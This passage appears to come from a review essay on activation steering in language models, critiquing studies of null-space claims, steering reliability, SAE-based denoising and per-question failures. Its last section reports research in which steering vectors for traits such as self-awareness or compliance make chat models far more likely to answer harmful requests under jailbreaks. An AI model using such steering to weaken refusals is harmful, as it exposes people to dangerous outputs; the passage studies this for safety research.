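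Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the free directions are the ones that all prompts share. They assume that adding prompts doesn't shrink this set, because the model's weights determine which directions have no effect on its output. But in a nonlinear network, the Jacobian depends on the activation as well as the weights. For example, if a model normalises its final activation to a fixed length, lengthening that activation doesn't change the output. The direction with no effect is then the activation's own, which differs from prompt to prompt.

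After that rescaling, the logits are dot products with the token vectors. If the model meets the spanning condition, as the Pythia models appeared to do, or nearly do, for their token vectors, every direction at that point affects the output. So a middle layer can have directions that are free on every prompt only if the later layers always discard them. The later layers may well discard some, but the proof does not show that they do.

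### What the measurements show

To estimate how many directions matter, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts and counted the axes along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 axes out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. From this they concluded that the models ignore 94% and 86% of the space. (Their own formula gives about 99% and 93%.)

However, 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 axes, so this method would label at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as unused no matter how many the model uses. It also measures where activations vary, not what later layers respond to, and Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that the two match.

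They tested this more directly by adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector and measuring how much the logits changed.

| Model and trait | Change from steering | Further change from the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |

If the added vectors lay mostly in ignored directions, the last column would be close to zero. If only the counted axes mattered, and mattered equally, and the steering vector lay entirely within them, a random vector would have about 12% of the steering vector's effect in Llama and 25% in Qwen. Across the five traits, it actually had 54–84% in Llama and 85–105% in Qwen.

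Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same numbers as support, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits even more. But we would expect this in almost any network, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so the replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are perpendicular, the total change for formality in Llama should be √(119.1² + 64.4²) ≈ 135, and the measured change was 137.

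The values of d in the first test may be low because the random vectors had length 1, regardless of the steering vector's length. If the steering vector had length 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

Differences were larger in a test with three kinds of prompt. On prompts like those used for extraction, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But d is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, so higher variance should normally make d smaller, although it can also make an estimate from few prompts less precise.

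### Different vectors with similar effects

A formality classifier is a coarse test because it reduces a whole text to one number, which many changes to the text don't affect. Researchers who judge a vector only by its trait score therefore can't tell it from many others. But these vectors affect the logits differently, so broader tests of behaviour could tell many of them apart.

Braun and colleagues found that clearly different vectors can steer about equally well, which supports this weaker claim. They extracted vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat using seven prompt types. A prompt could include the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or a combination of these. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type also tended to be easy to steer with the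 others.

Some of these vectors may differ where they are added to the model but act similarly in later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors from different extraction methods acted through functionally similar circuits, and that about 10% of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce the effect. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that keeping only the largest entries of a refusal vector, roughly half of them, worked as well as the full vector in several models. But the discarded entries made up only 5% of the squared length, so the reduced vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. This result therefore shows much less freedom to change the vector than the null-space argument suggests.

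A direction can even control a behaviour that the model normally produces by another route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed this for activation patching, which replaces part of one text's activation with the same part of another's. Suppose a network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so normally only the third matters. If we replace the component along (1, 1, 0) in the activation for x = 0 with the one from x = 1, the difference in the first number also changes the second, because the direction combines them. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, the same output as for x = 1.

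This effect can be checked against the effect of replacing the whole activation. In a real model, one misleading direction reduced the gap between two answers' logits by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole output slightly increased the gap. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that such a check measures only the size of an effect and can't show whether the direction is correct. In the three-number example, both effects equal 1, so the check would not reveal a problem.

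The difference of means is fairly safe from this error. In the example it would be (1, 0, 1), which has no dormant part because the second number never varies. Vectors that researchers optimise for their effect on behaviour are more prone to it.

### Steering that works on average

Early studies mostly reported the average effect of a steering vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question. They tested Llama 2-7B-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 multiple-choice datasets about personality, political views, sycophancy and attitudes to AI risk. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the logit of the target answer rose relative to that of the other answer.

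On many questions, steering reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable, and they made up almost half of several datasets. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Steering tended to work poorly on the same datasets in both models, which suggests that the behaviour or its examples matter more than the model.

The effect also depended on which letter the target answer had. On some datasets, Llama was easier to steer towards the target answer when it was option A, and on others when it was option B. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random, so the target answer was A as often as B. This balance keeps the letter out of the average vector, but the model can still respond to that vector differently depending on the letter.

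Tan and colleagues then applied the vectors to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually kept working, though less well on average, and a few failed. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback in practice, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

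Braun and colleagues found the same variation with all seven of their prompt types. Steering moved 29–43% of answers away from the target depending on the prompt type, and 3–50% depending on the dataset. Adding instructions or examples to the extraction prompts therefore did not solve the problem.

Steering may fail on some prompts because of where their activations start. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the most common kind of failed prompt had an activation with a negative component along the steering direction. These prompts made up between 30% and 90% of failures, depending on the type of fact. The paper concludes that the model does not represent the concept for those prompts, but their activations may instead start further from the target and need stronger steering.

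### Agreement between activation differences

Braun and colleagues found that the extraction set alone partly predicted which behaviours would be steerable. They measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

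This makes sense if the difference for a pair shows roughly how that text would have to change to express the behaviour. One vector suits nearly every text when the differences agree, but if they disagree, the average may suit few texts or even point the wrong way for some.

Collecting more pairs makes the average difference more precise but does not make the pairs agree, so a stable steering vector can still be unreliable. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a shared part and a random part that is perpendicular to it and three times as long. A single difference then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the shared direction. Averaging 150 pairs shrinks the random part about twelvefold and raises the similarity to 0.97, but each pair's difference is still about 70 degrees from the average. Braun found that 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, with a cosine similarity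 above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs, although this figure is slightly inflated because the 500 pairs included the 150.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. When the extraction prompts contained instructions but no answer, ten pairs were enough to reach a similarity of 0.95 in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better. This is probably because every positive text began with one instruction and every negative text with another, so all the differences share the change of instruction, just as the con-man texts share the change in role-play. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but not for choosing between formats.

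How well the two classes separate along the steering vector was also a good predictor, as it was for Bhattarai and Alhanai. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because it found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours between the size of the difference of means and how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour. But it did not divide the difference by the spread within each class, and classes with a large difference of means can still overlap if their activations vary even more. It also scored written text, whereas Braun and colleagues compared the logits of two answers, so the predictor may not work for longer replies.

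Braun also projected the activations onto the directions of trained classifiers and found that the two classes no longer overlapped, even for hard-to-steer behaviours. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours linearly, because he trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

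### When variety cleans a vector and when it blurs it

How varied examples affect a steering vector depends on what varies among them. In the table, two kinds of pair are equally common, and the first number in each difference represents a part of the target concept that stays the same.

| Activation differences | What the second number represents | Average | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
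| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | A nuisance, such as text length, that rises or falls | (1, 0) | The nuisance is gone |
| (1, 2) and (1, 2) | A nuisance that always rises with the target | (1, 2) | The nuisance comes along |
| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | A part of the target that reverses between contexts | (1, 0) | Most of the target is missing |

The main reason to vary the data is to turn the case in the second row into the one in the first. But the first and third rows contain the same numbers, with each difference having a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the average. Neither the vector nor the agreement score can therefore show whether variety has removed irrelevant features from the vector or averaged distinct directions together. To find out, a researcher would have to steer texts from each context separately and see whether the vector works in both. In the third case, two narrower vectors would work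 better than one general vector, as seemed to happen when researchers steered with general and specific truth directions.

Low agreement usually went with weak steering in Braun and colleagues' datasets, so blurring may have been common there. But low agreement also makes the average vector shorter, and they mostly added it without rescaling, so some of the weak steering may just be due to the shorter vector.

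Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, emphasise the cost of variety. They argue that diverse datasets add irrelevant features to concept vectors, especially for complex concepts such as sycophancy. They try to correct this with a sparse autoencoder that someone has already trained on the model:

1. Run the positive and negative examples through the SAE and record the strength of each feature.
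2. Score each feature by |ā₊ − ā₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²), where ā is its average strength in a class and σ² the variance.
3. Multiply the strengths of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, which was between 10 and 100 for Llama.
4. Rebuild the activations, put back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and compute the concept vector from the result.

For the difference of means, these steps amount to

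v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (ā₊ − ā₋) w

where the sum covers the chosen features and w is each one's direction. So the method removes nothing from the original vector. It adds so much of the most consistent features that the rest matters less.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts for each of six concepts. They defined the success rate as the increase, compared with no steering, in the share of outputs that had the desired quality. The method raised the average success rate from 19% to 26% for the difference of means and from 10% to 19% for probes. All 12 comparisons improved, but the smallest gain, for corrigibility, was one prompt out of 50. The method also had more chances to do well than the baselines, because Zhao and colleagues tried many values of its two extra settings, k and m.

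When they amplified the other features, success usually fell, which supports the idea that those features are mostly noise. But none of the experiments compared narrow with diverse extraction sets, so they don't show that diversity caused the noise. The method also doesn't filter out a nuisance that always accompanies the target. In the con-man texts, a feature for the role-play instruction would separate the two classes as well as a feature for deception, and the method would amplify both. Removing a consistent nuisance like this requires different pairs, because a filter or more pairs of the same kind would reduce only random noise.

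The SAE must also contain the right features, so its training data limit what it can clean. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes SAEs that missed a chat model's refusal direction because their training text came from a base model's corpus.

### Side effects on refusal

A vector that reliably steers its target can also change other behavior. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness affect safety. They steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

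Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful requests when unsteered and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model for purely practical aims, either to be more compliant or to answer in the JSON data format, also made it easier to jailbreak.

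A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. Sycophancy made models more likely to comply, as expected, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. The angle between a trait vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one of the jailbreaks, the cosine similarity between the two correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the trait's effect on unsafe answers in five of the six models, but there was no clear relation in the smallest model. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, so it probably mixes refusal with harmfulness.

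The same overlap affected responses to harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards refusal and sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The self-awareness vector pointed partly away from refusal and reduced these refusals.

If many vectors steer a trait about equally well, a researcher can look for one with fewer side effects. Li and colleagues tried the simplest approach, removing the part of the trait vector that lies along the refusal direction. This reduced the average effect on unsafe answers by 15–25% in five models and by 11% in the smallest. The overlap with the refusal direction therefore causes some of the side effect, but much less than one might expect from the near-perfect correlations.

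Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest. First, refusal may depend on several directions, as the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest, and the edited vector may still overlap with the others. Second, later layers may turn the vector into something that affects refusal, even though it is perpendicular to the refusal direction where the researchers add it. A third possibility is that the original overlap partly reflects something else that the trait vectors also contain, such as a general tendency to go along with requests.

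Li and colleagues edited finished vectors but did not change the data used to extract them. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter, so an answer that showed more of a trait could also be the more compliant one. Researchers could add pairs in which the trait changes but compliance doesn't, and pairs in which only compliance changes. If the side effects shrank, the extraction data would be part of the cause. If they didn't, the trait and refusal may be linked in the model itself.
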